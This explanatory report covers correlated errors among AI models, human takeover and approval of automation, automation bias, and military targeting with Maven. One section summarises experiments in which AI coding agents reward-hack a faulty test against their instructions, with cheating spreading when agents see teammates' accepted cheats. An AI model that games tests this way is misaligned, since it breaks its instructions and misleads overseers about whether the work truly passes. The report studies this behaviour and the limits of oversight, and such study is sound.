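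In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten types of classifier to identify land cover in an aerial image of farmland. The classifiers ranged from random forests, which combine many decision trees, to transformers, the design behind language models. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of about 39,000 pixels in every one of five training runs. In one run, 83 percent of the errors on pixels that all ten got wrong came from mistaking one particular class for another. The two classes reflect light too similarly for any of the classifiers to separate them. An eleventh architecture would presumably fail on the same pixels, but a sensor that measured plant height might help distinguish the classes.

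Models from the same family, which share a basic design and often training data, are especially likely to fail together. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, asked 17 models from eight families questions about pictures. On one benchmark, the correlation between models was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Giving each family a single vote recovered some of these answers, but gave weak families more influence and made the ensemble wrong on some easy questions.

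The problem may be milder for ordinary image classifiers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found correlated errors among them too, but less widely than among language models. None of these three studies tested pedestrian detectors, so the supply vehicle's developers would have to measure the correlation themselves.

### Correlated errors in language models

Military staff might ask several language models to check an intelligence summary, but the models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies.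 As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth. For $k$ models with an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, because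 the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many items.

A majority vote often does no better than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so the majority vote scored far below 98.4 percent. The table compares this result with those of Kohli and Bugaud, who weighted each vote by the model's accuracy.

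| Test | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs, first collection | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs, second collection | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Bugaud, everyday photographs | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Bugaud, questions that need several steps of reasoning | 17 | 64.0% | 64.3% |

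The comparison is a little unfair to voting because the best model is identified only after the test. A buyer who has to choose one model beforehand may choose badly, and voting gives some protection against that.

Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. A commander who consulted all three models would therefore learn little more than by consulting one.

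Buying models from different developers may do little to stop them from failing together. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between the models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The joint failure rate depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, so replacing a good model with a less accurate but more different one can raise it.

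### Agents that see one another's work

These models all answered separately, but AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, often work in teams and read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how this affects their errors.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the faulty test and told agents to report a task that they couldn't complete as specified. Vaid counted it as cheating if an agent used a trick anyway, for example by writing code that detected the test and returned that wrong answer.

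Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 percent did when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. If these rates held, two agents that cheated independently would both cheat on about one task in 200. That would rise to about one in 15 if the second agent could see the first one's accepted work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer built on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a copy of a model can be a useful check if it has a different job. But 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three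 rounds was 12 percent, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80 percent of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The teammate's code also showed agents how to pass the test, so they may have been copying a working method as much as following a bad example.

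Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that agents that read one another's work are not independent checks. A team that wants three separate opinions on a targeting plan should collect all three before any agent sees another's.

### Measuring the gain for a given system

Developers can measure how much a second model adds by running both on the same labelled test images. Suppose that among 10,000 images of people, network A misses 100, network B misses 150, and both miss 40. If their errors were independent, they would share only one or two misses. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.32, but adding B is still worthwhile because it catches 60 of A's 100 misses.

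The 40 joint misses also limit how much combining the models can help. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a scheme that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. In the example, no voting rule can find more than 99.6 percent of the people, so the developers can calculate the largest possible gain before they build anything.

The correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often three or more fail together, so evaluators need to count joint failures directly. Chen gave 67 language models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. Mistakes in the answer key would also make every model seem wrong at once, so the true gap between the observed and predicted rates may be smaller.

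Developers should count joint misses separately for each important condition, such as darkness or kneeling people, since two networks might complement each other by day and fail together at night. By the $3/p$ rule, to support a claim that both networks miss the same person only once in a million encounters, developers need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can feasibly validate full independence, although tests can justify modest confidence in it.

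Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave two models pairs of opposite statements, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that both accept only the false statement from two that both accept only the true one.

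### What a second channel can do

Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object to claims of a large, specific improvement. They suggest a more modest role for the diverse model, which is to reduce how often a conventional emergency system has to act. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system is meant to keep the plant within safe bounds so that the shutdown system is rarely needed.

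On the supply vehicle, the main network might classify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The rangefinder would then trigger an emergency stop at the last moment. A second network that treated every object as an obstacle could steer around the box much earlier. If this cut emergency stops from 100 a month to 30, the developers would know within weeks. They can show this benefit easily because the safety argument still depends on the rangefinder and the brakes.

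The conventional channel can stop the vehicle but can't finish the delivery, because ordinary software can't do the task that the AI was chosen for. For this reason, Adelard doubts that most AI systems will have a full conventional backup. It adds that some AI behaviour may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor it. A second AI system brings back the risk that both systems make the same errors.

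## Human supervisors who take over when automation fails

Many partly automated machines rely on a human supervisor who watches while the automation works and takes control when it can't continue. For example, somebody has to drive a supply vehicle when its network is unreliable and stopping would leave it under fire. Berzins expected this arrangement to last in the US Navy, because AI would not be trustworthy enough for full control of weapons in the foreseeable future.

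The naval team also found, unexpectedly, that a major cause of autopilot accidents in aircraft and cars was that the person did not understand the situation when the automation handed back control. The team drew this from published accounts and gave no percentage, so it is hard to say what share of accidents it explains. Later crash investigations suggest the same cause.

### How much time a takeover needs

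A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and recover control of the machine. If a driver needs five seconds to start braking, a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) travels 150 m in that time. With firm braking at 7.5 m/s², it needs another 60 m to stop. The warning therefore has to come at least 210 m before the obstacle, or seven seconds before the car would reach it at its original speed.

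Suppose instead that the warning comes 150 m before a stationary lorry:

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 60 m | The car just stops |
| 4 seconds | 30 m | 21 m/s |
| 5 seconds | None | 30 m/s |

At 47 mph, one second can be the difference between a near miss and a crash. A speed cap also helps the supervisor by giving them much more time to react. At 5 m/s, the supply vehicle covers only 25 m in five seconds.

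Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the alert was a sound or vibration, or if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

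The three-second average may understate how long drivers need to take over safely. Volunteers in a takeover experiment usually expect something to happen, unlike a commuter on an empty motorway. Researchers also usually stop timing when the driver first steers or brakes, which a driver can do before understanding what is going on.

### Failing to notice

Supervising a reliable machine is tiring because it is monotonous. Kroll and Berzins compare it to being a security guard who watches camera feeds instead of walking a patrol. The guard can see more of the site, but after long periods without incident comes to assume that nothing is happening.

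The largest collection of such failures comes from Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA reported in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that in 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

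For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for more than ten in 19 of those. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes in which investigators examined what drivers did, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. In one case, a Tesla at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus, and both the child and the bus would have been visible.

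These figures show how takeovers fail but not how often. They leave out drivers who looked up in time and braked, and people driving without any automation also hit things in plain sight. No one can calculate a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 allow a small comparison between drivers supervising automation and unassisted drivers. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a synopsis by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two Fords that were steering themselves at more than 70 mph at night. Each hit a stationary vehicle, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. Moments earlier in each case, the driver ahead had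 swerved around the same vehicle, though in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

Alarms can direct a supervisor's attention only if the supervisor still takes them seriously. Before the 2009 crash, Washington Metro dispatchers were getting 8,000 alarms a week, an average of one every 76 seconds, so the correct one about the crash site did not stand out. The false alarm rates of the monitors described earlier would put supervisors in much the same position.

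### Failing to understand what the machine is doing

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Kroll and Berzins treat it as a case of mode confusion. A survivable airspeed sensor failure disconnected the autopilot, and the flight-control software switched to a mode that no longer limited the angle at which the wings met the air. The pilot raised the nose and added thrust, which would have been appropriate with the limit in place, but without it the nose went too high and the aircraft stalled, its wings losing most of their lift.

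The other pilot had read the new mode aloud correctly, and the pilot at the controls had acknowledged it. The crew evidently knew the mode's name but not what they had to do in it. The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the nose was exceptionally high because the software handled extreme readings badly. It returned when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to cause the stall.

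The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain also had trouble recovering. Unlinked throttles put the ship into an unintended turn, and the crew then became confused about which of two consoles was in control. The ship ended up across the tanker's path.

The airliner, the destroyer and the Metro all used conventional automation, but mode confusion has also caused crashes in cars with learned components. When a Tesla driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot's steering switched off but its cruise control kept the car at speed. NHTSA studied 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off the steering this way without realising it. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the steering switched off, and the driver spent most of that time unaware that they had to steer.

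### The Uber crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 used machine-learned components, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The car's sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the employee had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down.

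The employee also got almost no help from the car. Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, so that it would not brake hard for false alarms, and relied on the employee to step in. Because of this delay, the audible warning came about 0.2 seconds before impact, with only three or four metres left to travel, which was too late for anyone to react.

### Losing the skill to act

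Automation takes over the routine work that would otherwise keep supervisors' skills up. Kroll and Berzins describe the result as a paradox in which fewer people become responsible for more of the system's behaviour, while each of them knows less about its current state and gets less practice at controlling it. The remaining manual work is also the hardest, because the automation stops working when conditions are bad.

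One of the few direct measurements of skill loss with AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

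That is a loss of about a fifth within months, among people who were still doing the job every day. But the study was not a randomised trial, the patients differed between the two periods, and the centres became busier, so the AI may not have caused all of the decline. Spotting a growth is also a different task from regaining control of an aircraft. The result is most relevant to the supply vehicle's supervisor if the job is to spot people in camera images that the network has already marked.

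### Checking that the driver is paying attention

Carmakers try to prevent inattention with driver monitoring. A sensor in the steering wheel checks for a hand, or a cabin camera tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings and may eventually switch the automation off.

Driver monitoring measures only a proxy for attention. NHTSA found that Tesla drivers had crashed while satisfying the company's monitoring rules. In its closing summary, NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak system for keeping drivers engaged and the wide range of conditions in which Autopilot worked.

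Ford's eye-tracking cameras had different weaknesses, according to the NTSB. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the inattention alert. If, to use invented numbers, the alert sounds after five seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looks at the navigation screen for four seconds and the road for half a second would look away 89 percent of the time without triggering it. The system also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The driver in San Antonio had been looking repeatedly at the car's screen, and the driver in Philadelphia, who was drunk, had probably been using a phone.

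The NTSB asked Ford to count short distractions over a longer period and to detect phones in the driver's line of sight. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. Testers in Europe and at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already apply stricter tests, but passing one doesn't prove that a system prevents crashes.

Even a perfect eye tracker would miss some inattention. Missy Cummings, who researches how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are elsewhere, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. This seems right, but monitoring is still worth using because many of the drivers in these crashes weren't looking at the road, and that is easier to fix than a wandering mind.

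### Did the Autopilot recall work?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly all its cars on US roads to keep drivers more attentive, and delivered the remedy as a software update. It is the biggest field test so far of an attempt to improve human supervision of a learned component. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Mode confusion | An optional setting in which overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
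| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers who stop watching once Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they switch it on |
| Persistent inattention | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Inconspicuous warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

In April 2024, just over four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six were losses of control on slippery roads, and five followed accidental steering overrides.

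When the regulator tested the cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The measure against mode confusion was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it.

Twenty crashes in four and a half months do not show that the remedy failed. That is between four and five a month, about three quarters fewer than in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. However, this comparison is heavily biased in Tesla's favour, because cars received the update gradually, crash reports take time to arrive, and the count of 20 was preliminary. A fair comparison needs the distance driven with Autopilot on, with and without the remedy, and NHTSA asked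 Tesla for those figures week by week.

Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA still seems not to have reached a finding on whether the update works, more than two and a half years after its investigation began. CBT News described Autopilot as already under investigation when NHTSA opened another Tesla inquiry in October 2025. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (September 2026) covers the recall and NHTSA's newer Tesla investigations but mentions no finding on the update.

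Some drivers have got around the safeguards. The same article describes an NBC News search that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported additional deaths from federal filings. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more capable system, which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals but still requires a watchful driver. Neither the videos nor the deaths come with a mileage figure, so they show that the problem persists, but not whether it has become rarer.

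On this evidence, other developers would be unwise to claim that similar software greatly reduces risk. They should at least measure how drivers behave before and after they release it, and avoid making its important parts optional.

### Early warnings

Berzins recommended that autopilots alert the supervisor as soon as they detect unusual conditions, before there is an emergency. The supervisor could then concentrate on the situation, and a crew could bring its most experienced pilot to the controls.

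This could help in fog, for example. If visibility is 100 m, a car at 30 m/s reaches an obstacle 3.3 seconds after it comes into view, which is too soon for a five-second takeover. A warning triggered by the fog can come minutes earlier. With the same brakes as before, a driver who needs five seconds to take over can stop within 100 m only from 16 m/s or less. If the early warning makes the driver alert enough to brake within two seconds, the safe speed rises to about 26 m/s.

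It is not clear whether current systems can give such warnings reliably. In March 2026 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of whether Tesla's FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers 3.2 million cars. By then the regulator had identified two incidents with injuries or deaths, which is too few to measure how often the warnings fail.

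Early warnings also bring back the problem of false alarms. A needless request to watch the road does much less harm than a needless emergency stop, so designers can tolerate more false warnings. But a driver who gets one on every misty morning and never meets an obstacle will learn to ignore them, as the Metro dispatchers did with their alarms.

### Practice and displays

Supervisors can keep their skills only by using them. Berzins recommended that safety drivers practise emergency recovery from many kinds of failure while they supervise an autopilot in routine conditions. The naval team did not test this recommendation and listed how to train such supervisors as a question for further research.

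Simulated failures could give the supervisor far more practice than real ones do. Suppose the supply vehicle needs a real takeover once in 500 trips and its supervisor oversees ten trips a day, five days a week. The supervisor would handle one real emergency about every ten weeks, and one simulated failure a day would add 50 practice runs in that time. Having something to respond to every day could also keep the supervisor more alert. However, a supervisor who is busy with a simulated brake failure may miss a real pedestrian, so the safest time to practise is probably when the vehicle is parked or a second person is watching the road. The drill must also look different from a real alarm at some point, or the supervisor may start to assume that every alarm is a drill.

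Experts disagree about how much operators can gain from better displays. Kroll and Berzins describe one group that thinks careful design can keep operators informed and prevent complacency. Another holds that automation changes the nature of the human's work, so any attempt to divide tasks neatly between person and machine must fail. Kroll and Berzins fall between the two groups and are more hopeful about mode confusion than about complacency.

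The accidents above support that distinction. A stall warning that stayed on throughout the stall would have removed a false cue for the Air France pilots, and a prominent light on the active console might have saved time for the McCain's crew, but neither change would help a driver who is asleep.

Some of the best changes may be to the controls. In most Teslas, a driver who adjusted the steering by hand switched Autopilot's steering off and had to turn it back on. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping on their own. The competing design removes one source of confusion about who is steering and lets drivers stay involved in steering. NHTSA compared designs, not crash rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

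## Human approval of AI recommendations

Some AI systems recommend a route, a diagnosis or a target, and nothing happens until a person approves it. That person has one advantage over a driver supervising Autopilot, which acts without waiting for approval. Armed forces like this arrangement because it gives them the speed of AI while a human still makes the decision. But it reduces errors only if the person rejects enough of the bad recommendations, and someone who has just accepted two hundred good ones may have stopped checking them.

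### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers usually call a person "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without their approval, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself unless they stop it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. If an officer overseeing a missile launcher falls asleep, a system that needs approval will not fire, but one that only allows a veto will fire every missile its software selects.

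Many people use the terms more loosely. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from the British AI security laboratory LASR, applies "in the loop" to anyone who can supervise, intervene in or override an AI system. Under that definition, an official can promise a human in the loop without promising that anyone will approve each action.

### What an approver needs

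Suppose a route planner is wrong in a share $e$ of its recommendations, and an officer rejects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and a share $r$ of the correct ones. Then

$$\text{errors carried out}=e(1-c),\qquad \text{good advice lost}=(1-e)\,r$$

If 50 of 1,000 proposed routes are wrong and the officer catches 60 percent of them, 20 bad routes get through. If the officer also rejects 5 percent of the good ones, the army loses about 48 usable routes.

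The value of $c$ depends first on whether the officer has independent information. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from faulty planning and 20 come from an outdated map, which still shows a bridge that was destroyed last week. An officer who checks every route against the same map can catch the 30 planning errors but will approve the other 20, however carefully they check.

The officer also needs time to check each route. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a route arrives every two minutes, the officer can properly check only one in five. The officer must be competent to judge the routes, since somebody who has never driven in the area may not recognise a bad road, and must be free to refuse them. If refusals need a written justification and approvals need one click, a busy officer will refuse only the routes with the most obvious mistakes.

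Automation bias can lower $c$ even when all these conditions hold. People may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, raises $r$ because people reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

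Making an AI system more accurate does not eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. So if an AI system improves from 90 to 99 percent accuracy, the people who approve its recommendations will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

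### What experiments have found

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

The average effect depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment with bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together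 69 percent. People who know the subject are apparently better at judging when to overrule the AI.

This gives some hope for human review of military images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. Given these figures, a human check should help a lot, provided the analyst looks at the image. But the figures are old, and the software has probably improved since. If Maven is now more accurate than the analysts, the same research suggests that their corrections could introduce more errors than they fix.

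The pooled experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, and most participants were not professionals at the task. Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 percent.

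In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied security decisions by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and then offering them advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with more knowledge. The study is weak evidence about AI experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered its quiz questions about AI correctly.

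### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in the same experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

Each participant classified ten aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, well tested or still in testing, and right or wrong. The participant could then keep or change their first answer.

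In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When that advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, with little difference between human and AI advisers. The civilians did not distinguish between well-tested advisers and those still in testing.

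The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

It isn't clear that training explains the cadets' advantage, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it does. The two surveys were three years apart, and in that time ChatGPT made many people more familiar with AI mistakes. The civilians were also right only 52 percent of the time in practice rounds, barely better than chance, compared with 77 percent for the cadets, although the adjustment should have accounted for some of this difference.

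The bigger problem is that bad advice was easier to catch in the experiment than it would be in a war. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, whereas a real approver may see a hundred good recommendations before a bad one. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody was tired or under fire. Unlike the radiologists, participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The design could not measure errors of omission.

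### Explanations and acceptance

Many developers hope that approvers will catch more mistakes if the AI explains its recommendation. For example, a target recognition system might highlight the pixels that made it classify a lorry as a missile launcher. An analyst who saw that those pixels showed a tree could reject the result.

The evidence that explanations improve people's decisions about AI recommendations is poor. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the final decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations across the 106 experiments they analysed.

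In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to check. A person can see at once whether a route drawn on the maze crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph of reasoning about the route takes as long as solving the maze.

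An explanation such as "this building is a barracks because of its layout and its distance from the naval base" is not much use to someone approving a target, because it sounds plausible and takes work to refute. "The newest image behind this classification is nine years old" is more useful, because it takes a second to understand and gives the approver a reason to stop. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 2025 review. It found that the best designs make people verify the output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. LASR adds that an AI often writes the explanation too, so the explanation may hide faults that the approver needs to know about.

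### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot used conventional rules rather than a learned component, but its crews had the same job as people who approve AI recommendations.

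The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had the authority to refuse to fire, but too little time and information to use it well. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), they had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, without focusing on recognising false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still in transit, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

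The F/A-18 incident shows how easily a person can move from in the loop to on the loop. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how an officer saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered the launchers to be readied. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the software fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign and Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Crews who trusted every report would be wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the software classified 99.99 percent of friendly aircraft correctly. The board recommended more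 operator involvement and control.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved far more decisions. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the system generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, an average of one every four minutes. However, officials told the New York Times that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, as printed in Oman Observer).

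The average gap between targets is 86 seconds, but how long anyone spent on each target also depends on how many people were working in parallel, which the Pentagon has not published. The best clue is an exercise before 2026 in which, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The table shows how much time one reviewer would have for each target at different staffing levels. Its last column uses a rate of 5,000 targets a day, which Kane and Chaudhry cite from a book about the programme.

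| People reviewing at any moment | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

Even these figures could mislead, because planners can study some targets months ahead and have to rush others. Official statements suggest that the rush was considerable. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours (Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*). Officials involved in a later inquiry told Bloomberg that staff had built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School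 That Killed 123 Children*.

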